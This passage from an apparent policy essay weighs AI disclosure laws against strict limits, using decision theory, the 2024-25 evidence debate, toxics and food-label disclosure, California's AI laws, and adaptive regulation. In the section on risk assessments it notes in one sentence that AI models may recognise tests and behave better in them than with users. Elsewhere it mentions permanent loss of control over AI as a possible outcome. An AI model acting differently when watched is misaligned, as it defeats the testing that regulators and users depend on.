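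But disclosure does not dominate strict limits, which do better in the severe world and worse in the mild one. Manski describes a similar problem in medicine, where a doctor can monitor a patient at risk of an illness or treat the patient aggressively. Aggressive treatment does more against the disease but has side effects that monitoring avoids. To choose well, the doctor has to know how large both the benefit and the side effects are.

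Even disclosure's dominance over inaction can be lost through a small change in the payoffs. Suppose that when risk is mild hardly anyone reads the reports, so the benefits of disclosure fall slightly short of its costs and the +2 becomes −1. Inaction is then better in the mild world, and disclosure no longer dominates. Someone who calls disclosure no regrets in this sense therefore needs to show that it has benefits unrelated to preventing catastrophe, and that these exceed its costs. For instance, disclosure could expose lesser faults or spare developers a badly informed law of the kind Ball feared.

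### Better on average, whatever one's odds

People who are willing to use probabilities can adopt a weaker standard than dominance. For them, a policy is no regrets if, under every camp's beliefs, it does better than inaction *in expectation*, meaning on average with each outcome weighted by its probability.

Let p be the probability that risk is severe. With the original scores, disclosure has an expected score of 2(1 − p) − 60p, or 2 − 62p, and inaction has −100p. Disclosure scores higher for every p, as a dominant policy must. If the +2 becomes −1, disclosure scores higher only when p is above 1/41, or about 2.4 percent. So if the most confident optimist in the legislature put severe risk at 3 percent, every member would still prefer disclosure, even though inaction would now be better in the mild world. An optimist who thought that reporting would delay valuable medicines might score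 disclosure at −5 in the mild world, and would then prefer it only if p were above 1/9, or about 11 percent.

People who agree that disclosure is better than inaction may still disagree about strict limits. The expected score of strict limits is −20 − 10p, which is higher than disclosure's original 2 − 62p when p is above 22/52, or about 42 percent. Someone who puts severe risk at 5 percent ranks disclosure first, inaction second and strict limits last. Someone who puts it at 50 percent ranks strict limits first, disclosure second and inaction last. Both would vote for a disclosure bill over no bill, but they would vote on opposite sides if the alternative were strict limits.

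The 42 percent threshold comes from made-up scores and depends heavily on how bad the severe world is assumed to be. If every score in that column were ten times worse, strict limits would become the better choice than disclosure once the chance of the severe world passed about 7 percent. A pessimist who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in ten could then reasonably prefer strict limits, and many pessimists think the worst outcomes would be far worse than anything an optimist has in mind.

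### The smallest worst-case regret

In decision theory, an action's regret is the gap between its score and the best score available in the world that turns out to be real. The minimax-regret rule, which goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage in 1951, is to choose the action whose largest possible regret is smallest.

In the mild world, disclosure has the best score, +2, so strict limits have a regret of 22. In the severe world, strict limits have the best score, −30, so disclosure has a regret of 30 and inaction 70. The last column of the table gives the larger of each policy's two regrets. Strict limits have the lowest figure, 22, so the rule for minimizing regret selects them over disclosure, even though disclosure is the policy that people call no regrets.

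Public planners use minimax regret for much the same reason that Narayanan and Kapoor avoid probabilities. According to Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, it gives officials a clear procedure without making them say how likely each scenario is. If every policy does terribly in some disaster, picking the policy with the best worst outcome can make the whole decision depend on tiny differences within that disaster, whereas minimax regret gives weight to the scenarios where the choice matters. *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (2022) applies the rule to global warming when planners know neither which climate model is right nor how much weight to give to future generations.

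However, Anderson and Zachary show that minimax regret is open to manipulation, because adding an option that nobody will choose can change the winner. Suppose a lobbyist adds a fourth policy, subsidies for AI developers, which scores +15 if risk is mild and −120 if it is severe. The best mild score is now 15, so the largest regret for strict limits rises to 35. The largest regret for disclosure stays at 30, and for subsidies it is 90. Minimax regret now selects disclosure, although the scores for disclosure and strict limits have not changed.

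The list of possible worlds also matters. An early minimax-regret analysis of climate policy assumed that one of six prominent climate models was correct. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) finds no justification for that assumption, since scientists have studied many other models. Dominance has the same weakness, because "better in every possible world" means better in every world someone thought to list, and the table has only two. A third might be one in which a published safety report helps someone carry out an attack, or one in which people misread a harmless result and rush through a bad law.

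### Keeping the choice open

The last meaning of "no regrets" is that a policy keeps options open at little expense. A legislature that mandates disclosure can still pass strict limits later, and the disclosures might provide evidence for that decision. The theory comes from Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and a paper by Claude Henry from the same year.

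The standard example of option value is a piece of wild land that an owner can develop now or later. Development is irreversible, and by the second period the owner will know more about what the wild land is worth. Suppose development would bring in 6 in the second period, while preservation would bring in either 0 or 10, with equal chances, depending on whether the land contains a useful plant. An owner who goes by averages compares 6 with 5, the average return from preservation, and plans to develop. An owner who waits to find out preserves the land if the plant is there and gets 10, and otherwise develops it and gets 6, for an average of 8. The option value of not developing at once is the difference between 8 and 6, which is 2.

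In general, if P and D are the uncertain later benefits of preserving and developing, and E stands for the average over the possibilities:

option value = E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D])

In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) describes option value as the value of information to someone who has kept the choice open. It can never be negative, because choosing after seeing the facts is at least as good on average as choosing before. Fisher also points out that option value does not depend on that person disliking risk.

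Option value can matter even when development has much higher expected benefits than preservation. In *Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1989) used the partly hypothetical example of a wild relative of corn from the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico, which might let breeders create a perennial crop. They put the expected future benefits of developing the land at $3.11 billion and those of preserving it at $0.76 billion. The option value was still $328 million, so development should wait unless its immediate benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than that amount.

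Applied to AI, the result favors the policy that keeps more choices open, but optimists and pessimists disagree about which policy that is. Pessimists can cite Fisher and Hanemann's *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (1986), in which the irreversible mistake is a failure to act. A government that controls pollution in a lake can lift the controls if it learns the lake was never in danger, but if it does nothing and the lake is ruined, later controls will not restore it. If uncontrolled AI development could end in permanent loss of control, the same reasoning supports strict limits now. Optimists can reply, with the OECD, that the costs of a policy can be irreversible too. A company that leaves the industry because of licensing may not return when the licensing ends.

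Disclosure preserves options only if nothing irreversible happens before people can act on the reports. It does not slow AI development, so under the most pessimistic forecasts it does not preserve those options.

The original result also assumes that evidence arrives at the same rate whatever the owner does, which Fisher and Hanemann's *Quasi-Option Value* (1985) calls "independent learning". That seems wrong for AI, because without a disclosure law much of the evidence stays inside companies. Optimists would add that some of it comes only from building and using new systems, and that strict limits would therefore delay the evidence legislators were waiting for.

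Still, as the argument from options shows, the table leaves out the possibility of passing a second policy later. Suppose the legislature requires disclosure now and adds strict limits if the reports point to severe risk. If the reports are reliable and the late limits make up half of the loss from waiting, this plan scores +2 in the mild world and −45 in the severe one. Its largest regret is 15, compared with 22 for immediate limits, and immediate limits have the better expected score only for people who put the probability of severe risk above about 59 percent. The plan's advantage depends on whether legislators would act on the reports in time.

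*AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji, et al., 2025) compares five American proposals for governing AI and recommends a related strategy. It advises policymakers to invest first in what several of the proposals need to succeed, such as skilled staff, so that they can act now and still choose between the proposals later.

In its usual sense, "no regrets" compares disclosure with inaction, not with every other policy a legislature might adopt. In 2001 the IPCC mentioned a broader definition, under which a no-regrets policy must also not preclude even more beneficial outcomes, for example by locking a country into one course, but it noted that researchers on cutting emissions had not adopted it. By that standard, a pessimist could refuse to call disclosure no regrets until someone showed that weak laws do not crowd out strong ones, and an optimist could refuse until someone showed that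 weak laws do not lead to strong ones.

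## Regulating in order to learn

Keeping a choice open is useful only if people know more by the time they choose. Disclosure laws are meant to supply that knowledge, and some supporters think this is reason enough to pass them, even though publishing a document does not by itself make an AI system safer. They argue that uncertainty about whether advanced AI is dangerous is itself a reason for a legislature to act. This argument developed in 2024 and 2025, during a dispute about how much evidence is needed to justify an AI law.

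### Whether thin evidence is a reason to wait

In September 2024, the month of the SB 1047 veto, seventeen researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024) that governments should have strong evidence of a risk before they adopt "highly committal" policies against it. A major law passed without that evidence, they argued, might do more harm than good. They particularly wanted research on marginal risk, such as what a would-be poisoner could learn from a chatbot but not from a search engine.

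They did not define "highly committal". A licensing system would presumably count, but a duty to publish test results presumably would not, because they thought transparency requirements would help people analyze risks. They also suggested a registry of capable models and an early warning system that combined laboratory tests with reports of misuse. But they wanted further study of what companies should disclose and to whom.

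Casper and colleagues replied in February 2025 that demanding too much evidence before acting can make the evidence harder to get. They accepted that a poor understanding of AI may sometimes justify postponing substantive regulation, but argued that it is a reason to go ahead with process regulation. If a government bans a type of model because of a mistaken fear, society loses the model and may never find out that it was harmless. If the government instead makes companies register their models, they do some needless paperwork, but the records may help correct the mistake.

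They also suspected that calls for evidence were often a way to stall. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and fossil fuel companies later used similar arguments about the climate. Casper and colleagues complained that five of the seventeen researchers had company ties that the 2024 article did not list, including a vice president of AI research at Meta. Readers should have known about those ties, but the ties do not show that the article's argument was wrong, and the article also asked for more industry transparency. The two sides disagreed mainly about whether research or disclosure should come first. The seventeen wanted more research to work out which disclosures to require, while their critics thought that researchers needed the disclosures first.

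### Why the existing evidence may be lopsided

Casper and colleagues think the evidence about AI is skewed as well as thin, and they give six reasons. One is that companies choose what to publish, as Microsoft did with Bing Chat. Another is that researchers study what they can easily measure. A model trained not to insult a group of people, for example, may still link that group with unflattering words in ways that are harder to detect. A third is that unprecedented disasters leave no record until they happen, as with the *Challenger* launch.

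Their other three reasons concern the people who do the research. AI researchers come mostly from a few countries and may miss problems elsewhere, such as caste discrimination in India. They also care a great deal about performance. An analysis of 100 prominent machine learning papers from 2008 to 2019 found that they invoked values such as accuracy and efficiency far more often than user rights and ethical principles. Finally, industry funds much of the research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the top 20 contributors of papers to a leading AI conference in 2023, and most academic computer scientists in another study had at some point worked for large technology companies or taken their money.

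These are good reasons not to be reassured by a lack of evidence, but they do not show how large the hidden risks are. An optimist could also point out that companies face some pressure to overstate risks, since describing a model as powerful enough to be dangerous may attract investors.

A transparency mandate would correct only some of these biases. It would limit companies' freedom to publish selectively and give independent researchers material that they would otherwise have to get through a company. It would not help with harms that nobody knows how to measure. Whether it would help with unprecedented disasters depends largely on what the law makes companies disclose. Before the last *Challenger* launch, a report on the shuttle's results would have listed nine successes and omitted the engineers' warnings, unless it also had to cover their concerns.

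### What fifteen process rules would reveal

Casper and colleagues proposed 15 objectives for governments that want better evidence. None requires a government to decide in advance which AI risks are real. The table groups the objectives by what people would learn.

| What people would learn | Objectives |
|---|---|
| Who is building which systems | Registration of frontier models, including unreleased ones; basic information on each model's size and intended behavior; reports on computing power and where it is |
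| What might go wrong | Government institutes that study risks and test systems; developers' own risk assessments; assessments by independent outsiders |
| How developers are preparing | Plans to reduce risks; descriptions of security measures; documents on whether and how the developer can shut a system down |
| What happens in use | Regular monitoring reports after release; prompt incident reports; labels on AI-generated content |
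| Whether developers' accounts hold up | Public access to redacted documents and official access to full ones; court powers to compare a defendant's documents with its competitors'; whistleblower protections |

The power to compare documents in court is the least familiar of these. If a company's model caused harm, a judge could compare its safety plans with those of other developers, and a much weaker plan would count against it. Casper and colleagues expect this to push companies towards better practices without officials having to specify them. None of the seven jurisdictions they compared in February 2025 had such a rule. The United States and the United Kingdom had met only one of the 15 objectives, by setting up a government AI institute, while the European Union had fully met nine.

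The objectives differ in how much they would help settle the dispute over catastrophe. Labels on AI-generated pictures are useful against fraud, but they don't show whether people could lose control of an advanced system. Risk assessments and shutdown procedures are much more relevant to that question. California's SB 53 includes some relevant measures, with its published frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower rules, but it does not require independent assessments or reports on computing power.

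By mid-2025 the two sides of the evidence dispute had largely converged. The California expert report by Bommasani and colleagues, which cited Casper and colleagues, recommended what it called evidence-generating policy. It also counted more than past harms as evidence, noting that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive damage. One of its historical examples supports both sides. ExxonMobil's researchers forecast global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy while the company publicly called such forecasts uncertain. The predictions were good evidence decades before most of the damage, but they were of little use to legislators while the company kept them internal.

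All seventeen researchers then signed a follow-up article in *Science* in July 2025, along with three people who had worked on the California report. The seventeen included Narayanan, a prominent optimist about catastrophic risk. They now recommended that governments *require* major AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices, especially to the public, and acknowledged that industries had used appeals to evidence to justify inaction. This time they listed their company ties. They still wanted strong evidence for substantive rules, but now proposed to get it through disclosure.

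### From a legal duty to a better decision

A legislature can learn from a disclosure law only if the information exists, the company discloses it, someone competent reads it, the information bears on a disputed question, and a decision is still open. If each of these conditions independently had an 80 percent chance of being met, all five would be met only about a third of the time.

Information about a product's dangers may be missing because nobody wrote it down. Lawyers who advise companies against recording dangers can cite cases such as a lawsuit over the Ford Pinto, decided by an appeals court in 1981, in which Ford's internal documents counted against it. A law can force a company to carry out and record a risk assessment, but it cannot ensure that the tests are good. AI models can often tell when they are being tested, as Bommasani and colleagues noted in their California report,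 so they may behave better in tests than they later do with users.

Companies can also comply without saying much. A 2024 index of 14 major developers gave them average transparency scores of 31 percent on what they did to reduce risks and 15 percent on their models' effects on society. A mandate can raise those scores, but the company still writes the text and proposes the redactions. Legal definitions can leave out important events. California's, for example, exclude the theft of a model's weights if nobody gets hurt.

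Even a frank report is useful only if people read it and can judge what it says. Several people who commented on a draft of the California report doubted that the state had the technical staff to regulate AI, and a few doubted that meaningful oversight was possible at all. Publishing reports helps because journalists, academics and campaigners, who are often the first to notice a technology's harms, can then read them. Incident reports that go only to a state emergency office have far fewer readers.

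A report can be detailed, accurate and widely read without addressing what people dispute. For example, Ball and Kokotajlo disagreed about whether methods that fix faults in today's models would still work on much stronger ones, and a company could publish hundreds of pages about today's models without dealing with that question.

Finally, the evidence has to arrive early enough to act on. Lawsuits eventually revealed what tobacco companies knew, but only after the damage to public health was done. Governments can be slow even when they have good evidence and a simple remedy. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, but the United States did not require belts in new cars until 1968. Bommasani and colleagues think society has only a fraction of that time to act on AI.

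### Two decades of factory reports

The best-known American attempt to regulate an industry by disclosure is the Toxics Release Inventory. A 1986 law requires manufacturing plants with ten or more full-time employees to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release if they make or use more than a threshold amount of it. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures. Nobody had tracked these releases before 1987, and no federal rule limited them as such. According to Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, one likely reason for the lack of limits is that the EPA had to set them on health grounds alone, which for many toxic chemicals would have meant a limit of zero, at enormous cost. As with AI, the government could require disclosure when strict limits were not feasible.

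Reported releases fell by more than 45 percent between 1988 and 1994, but it is hard to know how much of the decline was real, and harder to know whether the reports caused it. The EPA praised the program as one of the country's most "common-sense, cost-effective tools" for protecting health and the environment, and by 2004 about 35 states had some form of expanded disclosure law.

Reporting thresholds are part of the difficulty. A plant that cuts its use of a chemical to just below the threshold can stop reporting, so its remaining releases no longer appear in the data. Using Massachusetts figures, Bennear (2008) estimated in *What do we really know?* that this could account for up to 40 percent of the state's reported decline. When researchers ranked plants from cleanest to dirtiest and divided them into four groups, the thresholds could put plants in the wrong group up to 45 percent of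 the time. AI laws have thresholds too. California does not require a transparency report from a developer that trains a model with slightly fewer than 10²⁶ operations, even if better methods have made that model as capable as last year's largest.

The figures were also unreliable in other ways. Plants reported their own releases, the EPA checked only about 50 of them in its quality surveys, and some plants reported totals smaller than the sum of their parts.

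To find out why reported releases fell, Bui studied oil refineries, which were among the largest producers of toxic by-products and had few ways to switch to unlisted chemicals. She linked their reports to confidential census data on what each plant consumed, produced and spent on pollution control. The refineries had become much cleaner without changing their products or ingredients. Their toxic releases into the air rose and fell with their emissions of other pollutants that the government already limited, such as sulfur and nitrogen oxides. Refineries that spent more on controlling those pollutants also released fewer toxic chemicals. Much of the improvement credited to disclosure therefore seems to have been a side effect of the limits on other pollutants.

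Earlier researchers had thought investors were responsible because they found that the share prices of polluting companies fell unusually far when the EPA released the data, which would give managers a reason to clean up. Bui noticed that they had wrongly treated each company as an independent case. Every company's figures came out on the same day, so anything else that moved the market that day moved many of the shares together. When she corrected for this, the effect on oil companies was no longer statistically significant. A separate study she co-wrote found no effect of the reports on Massachusetts house prices.

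She did find that refineries had significantly lower toxic releases relative to their size in states with stricter rules, such as targets for reducing toxic chemicals. She concluded that disclosure probably worked mainly through state and local governments, which used the data to regulate. That is encouraging for anyone who hopes legislators will learn from AI disclosures, but less welcome to an optimist who fears that disclosure mandates will lead to stricter rules. The study covers only one industry, and states with stricter rules may differ from others in ways the data do not capture.

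The inventory has arguably done more to produce knowledge than to put pressure on companies. Without it, nobody could have discovered how much the older rules on other pollutants were helping. But because nobody had measured releases before 1987, no study can directly test how plants responded when reporting began. Legislators who want to know whether AI disclosure laws make developers more careful face the same problem, since they have only patchy records of what developers did before the laws.

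Disclosure programs can also shrink, and a legislature can lose evidence it counts on without any vote to repeal the law. In December 2006, the EPA let more plants file a short form instead of a detailed one to reduce the burden on companies. GAO's *EPA Actions Could Reduce Environmental Information Available to Many Communities*, a report to Congress from its auditing agency, examined the change.

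### Food labels and the case against disclosure

American food labels, which AI policymakers often cite as a model, have a weaker record. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* reports that in 1994 the Food and Drug Administration sampled products at random and found that 48 percent misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later gave up random checks, as did the Department of Agriculture, which regulates meat labels. Between 1998 and 2008 the Food and Drug Administration won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Federal law allows competitors, but not consumers, to sue. In 2014 the Supreme Court allowed the juice company POM Wonderful to sue Coca-Cola over a drink's pomegranate claims, although federal officials had investigated POM's own claims about preventing disease.

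Labels can also change behavior in unintended ways. After a federal rule required companies to declare sesame, an allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient, because companies were less likely to face a penalty for declaring too much than too little. An AI developer could respond to a disclosure law the same way, by listing every conceivable danger so that no one could accuse it of hiding the serious ones.

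The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue against disclosure laws in general, saying that most people neither understand nor benefit from the large amount of information these laws produce. For example, borrowers taking out federal home loans face some 50 different disclosure forms, which do little to stop predatory lending. Similarly, hardly anyone reads privacy policies.

The best-known defense, by Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, came before much of that criticism. In a 2007 book on 18 disclosure policies, they agreed that many fail or backfire. But they thought disclosure could work if it gave people information they could act on, people acted on it, and companies then responded. They also thought policies could improve over time. Graham later applied this second argument to AI in *Disclosure Dilemmas*, using the example of corporate financial reports. When Congress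 first required these in the 1930s, it set no standard format and left out railroads and banks. Felix Frankfurter, then an adviser to President Roosevelt, called the requirement "a modest first installment". Over the following decades, investors came to rely on the reports, accountants and rating agencies built businesses around them, and Congress strengthened the rules after successive crises.

The criticism is strongest where the intended reader is a busy shopper or borrower. Few people expect ordinary users to read a frontier developer's safety framework, and disclosure might work if a small number of capable specialists read it. In that respect AI disclosure is more like financial reporting than like a privacy policy. But investors had their own money at stake and could pay analysts to read for them, while the academics and journalists who read AI safety reports often have no money at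 stake and can't pay for analysts. Graham also warned that disclosure can take years or decades to produce safer products, so a pessimist who expects the decisive events within a few years can agree with everything she wrote and still think disclosure will work too slowly.

### California's first AI disclosure law

Since January 2026, California's AB 2013, a separate law from SB 53, has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* uses the law to illustrate three fallacies about disclosure. Two of the paper's writers, Rishi Bommasani and Daniel Ho, had signed the 2024 call for more transparency, so the criticism comes from people who want disclosure to work.

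The information a transparency law requires may not serve the law's purpose. A novelist who wants to know whether a company trained a model on her book needs some way to search the training data, but AB 2013 requires only a general statement about whether the data include copyrighted work. An early version of the bill required "a description" of the data, which became "a high-level summary" after industry objected.

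Another is to assume that companies will comply fully and truthfully. AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it, and the likely penalty, under California's unfair competition law, is at most $2,500 per violation. A company that admits to using copyrighted books may face an expensive lawsuit, so it could rationally disclose too little and risk the penalty. Outsiders would struggle to detect the omission, because a model's answers usually don't reveal everything it was trained on.

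The remaining fallacy is assuming that accurate information will change what companies do. If all the good models were trained on much the same material, a customer who objects to one company's data has no better alternative.

The first disclosures gave little detail. OpenAI said in a short statement that it used public data, data from partners, data from users and trainers, and synthetic data. Google issued one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube. Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to cover everything on the law's list, but even its summary gave outsiders too little to press for specific changes. Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it compelled speech and destroyed trade secrets.

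SB 53 avoids some of these problems. It specifies the topics that a safety framework must cover, makes the attorney general responsible for enforcement, and allows penalties of up to $1 million. Shoppers need a safer competitor to switch to, but legislators, the most important readers of these disclosures, can change the rules for every company. However, SB 53 does not specify how much detail a summary of a risk assessment must contain, and it lets each company choose its own format. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* recommends a common format and a single website for all disclosures, so that researchers and journalists can compare companies.

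## Rules designed to change as evidence arrives

A disclosure law can reveal good evidence without obliging anyone to act on it. Planned adaptive regulation is meant to address this by writing into a rule a schedule for revising it and a source of evidence for the people who will do so. An optimist might accept such a rule for AI, expecting officials to relax it if no danger appeared, and a pessimist might accept a weak version, expecting them to tighten it. Both would be relying on governments to revise rules as planned, which governments have rarely done.

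### Thirty-two candidates

In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) looked for American programs that worked this way, mostly in environmental, health and safety regulation. They counted a program only if it committed in advance to reassessing an existing rule from scratch and someone systematically tried to gather new facts for the reassessment.

McCray and colleagues had reason to expect plenty of examples. A 1946 law lets people petition federal agencies to amend their rules, and Presidents Carter, Reagan, George H. W. Bush and Clinton all told agencies to reexamine old ones. But only Bush's 1992 review, which gave agencies 90 days to go through their regulations, left a public account of what they did. The researchers began with two government lawyers' summary of that review. It covered nearly 40 agencies, but they found only eleven programs in it worth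 examining. They found another twelve by talking to lawyers, officials and others, and nine government-wide initiatives brought the total to 32.

They then checked whether each program had happened and had changed any substantive rules. More than half failed. Six were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that any agency had kept them. In other cases, agencies had changed rules without gathering evidence or had gathered evidence without changing any rules. The federal road safety agency, for example, published a series of reports on how its past rules had worked, but its staff knew of no rule that it had adjusted as a result. An AI disclosure law could easily fail in the same ways.

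The search, which was informal and may have missed others, found five programs: air quality standards, aircraft safety, the monitoring of drugs after approval, human nutrition standards, and animal nutrition standards. That is still a small number after more than three decades of presidential orders.

### How the air quality standards changed

The Environmental Protection Agency's program for six common air pollutants is the most developed of the five. In 1977 Congress required a scientific review of each standard every five years, a provision it added while reconciling the House and Senate versions of a bill.

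A review starts with the agency's research staff, who summarize what is known about the pollutant's effects on people. A committee of outside scientists then checks the summary. The agency's policy officials consider whether to recommend a new limit to the agency's head only after that check. This order makes it harder for officials who dislike a rule's likely cost to influence the summary.

The reviews mattered most for particulate matter, the tiny particles in smoke and exhaust, where they changed what the government thought it should measure as well as how much to allow. Early policy targeted visible black smoke, so the agency measured the total quantity of particles in the air. Later studies linked the worst health effects to smaller particles, and the agency changed the standard to cover those under 10 micrometers across, and later those under 2.5. Congress had helped by giving the agency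 more research money than it asked for, and the National Academies guided a ten-year program of studies aimed at the coming reviews. Like visible smoke, California's computing threshold may turn out to be easy to measure but only loosely related to the danger.

The agency often missed its five-year deadlines, and several reviews began only after lawsuits and court orders. But it completed reviews for all six pollutants, relaxing some standards and tightening others. That record should interest both camps, since each suspects that AI rules would move only in the direction it dislikes.

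McCray and colleagues noticed that in all five programs, the people who assess the evidence are separate from those who decide on the rule. After cargo doors failed on some DC-10 aircraft in 1974, Congress made this separation complete in air safety by moving the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, out of the department that houses the aircraft regulator. The board also studies near misses, so it can learn about dangers before anyone dies.

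The drug program was weaker because the Food and Drug Administration relied on doctors to report side effects, and a busy doctor first had to suspect a treatment he or she had chosen. AI incident reporting has a similar weakness when it depends on developers to recognize faults in their own products. In 2006, after the scandal over the painkiller Vioxx, the Institute of Medicine proposed that officials review all the evidence on each new drug after five years on the market, and that a new organization find money for the studies.

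Scheduling a review can also lead to new evidence, because researchers and funders have little reason to study a question the government regards as closed. But no agency had enthusiastically promoted scheduled reviews. Officials worried about looking indecisive and about enforcing a rule that might soon change, and some said they could not afford to revisit old rules. Interest groups on both sides did not push for them either. McCray and colleagues guess that companies would rather have a bad rule than a changing one, and that public interest groups expect to be outspent every time a rule reopens.

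California's SB 53 includes a little planned adaptation. By January 1, 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the act's definitions, including which models and developers it covers. This could keep the law from becoming outdated, but the legislature would have to pass a new law to adopt any recommendation. The act also has no provision for how the state should respond if the disclosures are alarming.

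### What frequent change costs

In *Periodic Review of Agency Regulation*, Bennear and Wiener (2021) give two reasons for revising rules on a schedule. Rules accumulate until some overlap or become obsolete, and the world keeps changing after regulators have made their predictions. A single review would address these problems only temporarily.

Reviews should be more frequent when the facts change quickly, because the agency would learn more from each one, and less frequent when each review places a heavy burden on the agency and everyone else. Legislators seldom reason this way. *Pursuing Periodic Review of Agency Regulation* (Bennear and Wiener, The Regulatory Review, 2021) reports at least 20 federal statutes that set a fixed interval, typically without explaining the choice, and at least 20 more that call for review only "periodically" or "from time to time". Agencies were more likely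 to carry out reviews when the statute named a number of years. The five years used for air pollution would be far too long for AI, because findings about models go out of date so quickly.

Supporters of disclosure might overlook the drawbacks of frequent review. Agency staff have to take time from other work to collect and analyze data, and they may have to admit that their earlier analysis was wrong. Companies find it harder to plan, and the people a rule protects can rely on it less. A company that expects a rule to soften may also put off complying. For instance, few AI developers would build a good system for detecting incidents if they thought that a reporting duty would lapse in two years.

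Bennear and Wiener also describe a political advantage. The prospect of review can break a deadlock, because people will accept a rule they doubt if they know they can contest it again later. This helps explain how two camps with opposite expectations could agree on a first AI law. It works only if they trust later revisions to follow the evidence, and a review clause also gives lobbyists a chance to seek changes for other reasons. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) describes campaigners' warnings against changing the EU's AI Act in response to American pressure, and observes that some rules change with the general political climate.

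A more basic problem with waiting for experience is that some of it comes too late to be useful. The next review can correct a mistaken air quality standard, but not a permanent loss of control over AI. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends adaptive regulation as the default for new technologies but proposes separate strategies for extreme risks. Regulators would first specify the worst outcomes and then use scenarios to plan for them.

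### A company that knows more and worries less

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) study this problem mathematically in *Robust Technology Regulation*. In their model, a technology is either beneficial or harmful, and nobody knows which. A company chooses the technology's level of development, which can represent the amount of research, the number of users or something similar. Further development does more good if the technology is beneficial and more damage if it is harmful, and the company cannot undo it.

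A regulator and a company start with the same estimate of the danger. Both learn as development proceeds, but the company sees everything the regulator sees and possibly more. The company is also less cautious, perhaps because other people would bear much of the harm, because it would keep an outsized share of the benefits, or because it is racing its competitors. If *v* is society's payoff and *u* is the company's, then *u* = *g*(*v*), where *g* is an increasing convex function (one that curves upward). The company therefore gives large gains more weight relative to losses than the regulator does, and given the same evidence, it would take development at least as far as the regulator would.

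The regulator does not know what the company might learn, so Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule with the best guaranteed result whatever the company learns. The rule they find is a moving limit. The company may develop the technology freely and without any special tax up to the limit, but not beyond it. The regulator sets the limit where she would stop if she were running the project herself on her own evidence, and moves it outward when that evidence is reassuring and inward when it is worrying.

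The proof that this works is fairly simple. If the company stops before the limit, it must have seen something discouraging, and the regulator, who is more cautious, would also have wanted to stop if she had seen it. If the company reaches the limit, development has gone exactly as far as the regulator would have taken it. On average, she therefore does at least as well as she would have done by controlling the project directly, and she gains whenever the company's private knowledge makes it stop early. No rule can guarantee her a better result than direct control, because the company might know nothing extra.

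A company at the limit will often say it has become more confident and should be allowed to continue. It may be right, and its evidence might persuade the regulator if she could see it. But it may have only what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism, meaning it has become confident enough to continue by its own standards but not by hers. She cannot tell which is true by asking, and Koh and Sanguanmoo show that inviting the company to report its beliefs does not improve the guarantee. Requiring it to disclose test results is more useful, because evidence she can check can change her own estimate and so move the limit.

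### Five quiet years

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how weak optimism arises. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a technology is dangerous. If it is, it has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster in each year of use, and if it is safe, it never causes one. Five years then pass without a disaster. This is evidence of safety, but not very strong evidence, because even a dangerous technology would have a 59 percent chance of getting through five years. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the technology is dangerous is now

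(0.1 × 0.9⁵) / (0.1 × 0.9⁵ + 0.9) ≈ 0.06

| Years without a disaster | Chance that the technology is dangerous | Chance, as seen from the start, of a disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0% |
| 5 | 6.2% | 4.1% |
| 10 | 3.7% | 6.5% |
| 13 | 2.7% | 7.5% |

A company willing to continue whenever the chance of danger is below 12 percent starts at once and becomes more confident with each year without incident. A regulator who accepts no more than 3 percent would not have let it start. She would agree only in the thirteenth such year, and only because someone else had taken the risk in the meantime.

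The company in this example hides nothing. Both sides have the same evidence and reach the same estimate. They disagree only about how much risk is acceptable, so full disclosure would not change what either side wants to do.

In the worst case in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the company either receives conclusive bad news or hears nothing, and hearing nothing reassures it just enough to make the next step seem barely worthwhile. It therefore goes beyond the level that seemed sensible at the start, where it would have stopped if it could learn nothing, and sometimes it takes a harmful technology to the maximum level. Koh and Sanguanmoo therefore reject the common assurance that developers will keep AI safe by releasing it gradually and learning as they go, a view they illustrate with a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

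They also think weak optimism fits AI researchers who warn about powerful systems while continuing to build them. It may, but there are other explanations. For example, some believe less careful people would build the systems if they stopped, which is a view about competitors and not the technology.

A tax gives less protection than a limit. The regulator can set the tax so that the company initially stops where she would, but as the company grows more confident, the tax no longer holds it back enough. In one example, which uses a standard scale of risk aversion, the regulator scores 2. If the company is less cautious and scores 1.6, the worst result under a tax is bad but bounded. At 1.4, the potential loss grows without limit as the technology becomes more powerful.

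### When everyone learns the same things

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman reached gentler conclusions in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, too, companies ignore some of the damage they might do, and society learns about the danger over time. They find that gradual adoption is generally best. If the possible damage is large enough and grows with the technology's productivity, a faster-improving technology should be adopted more slowly.

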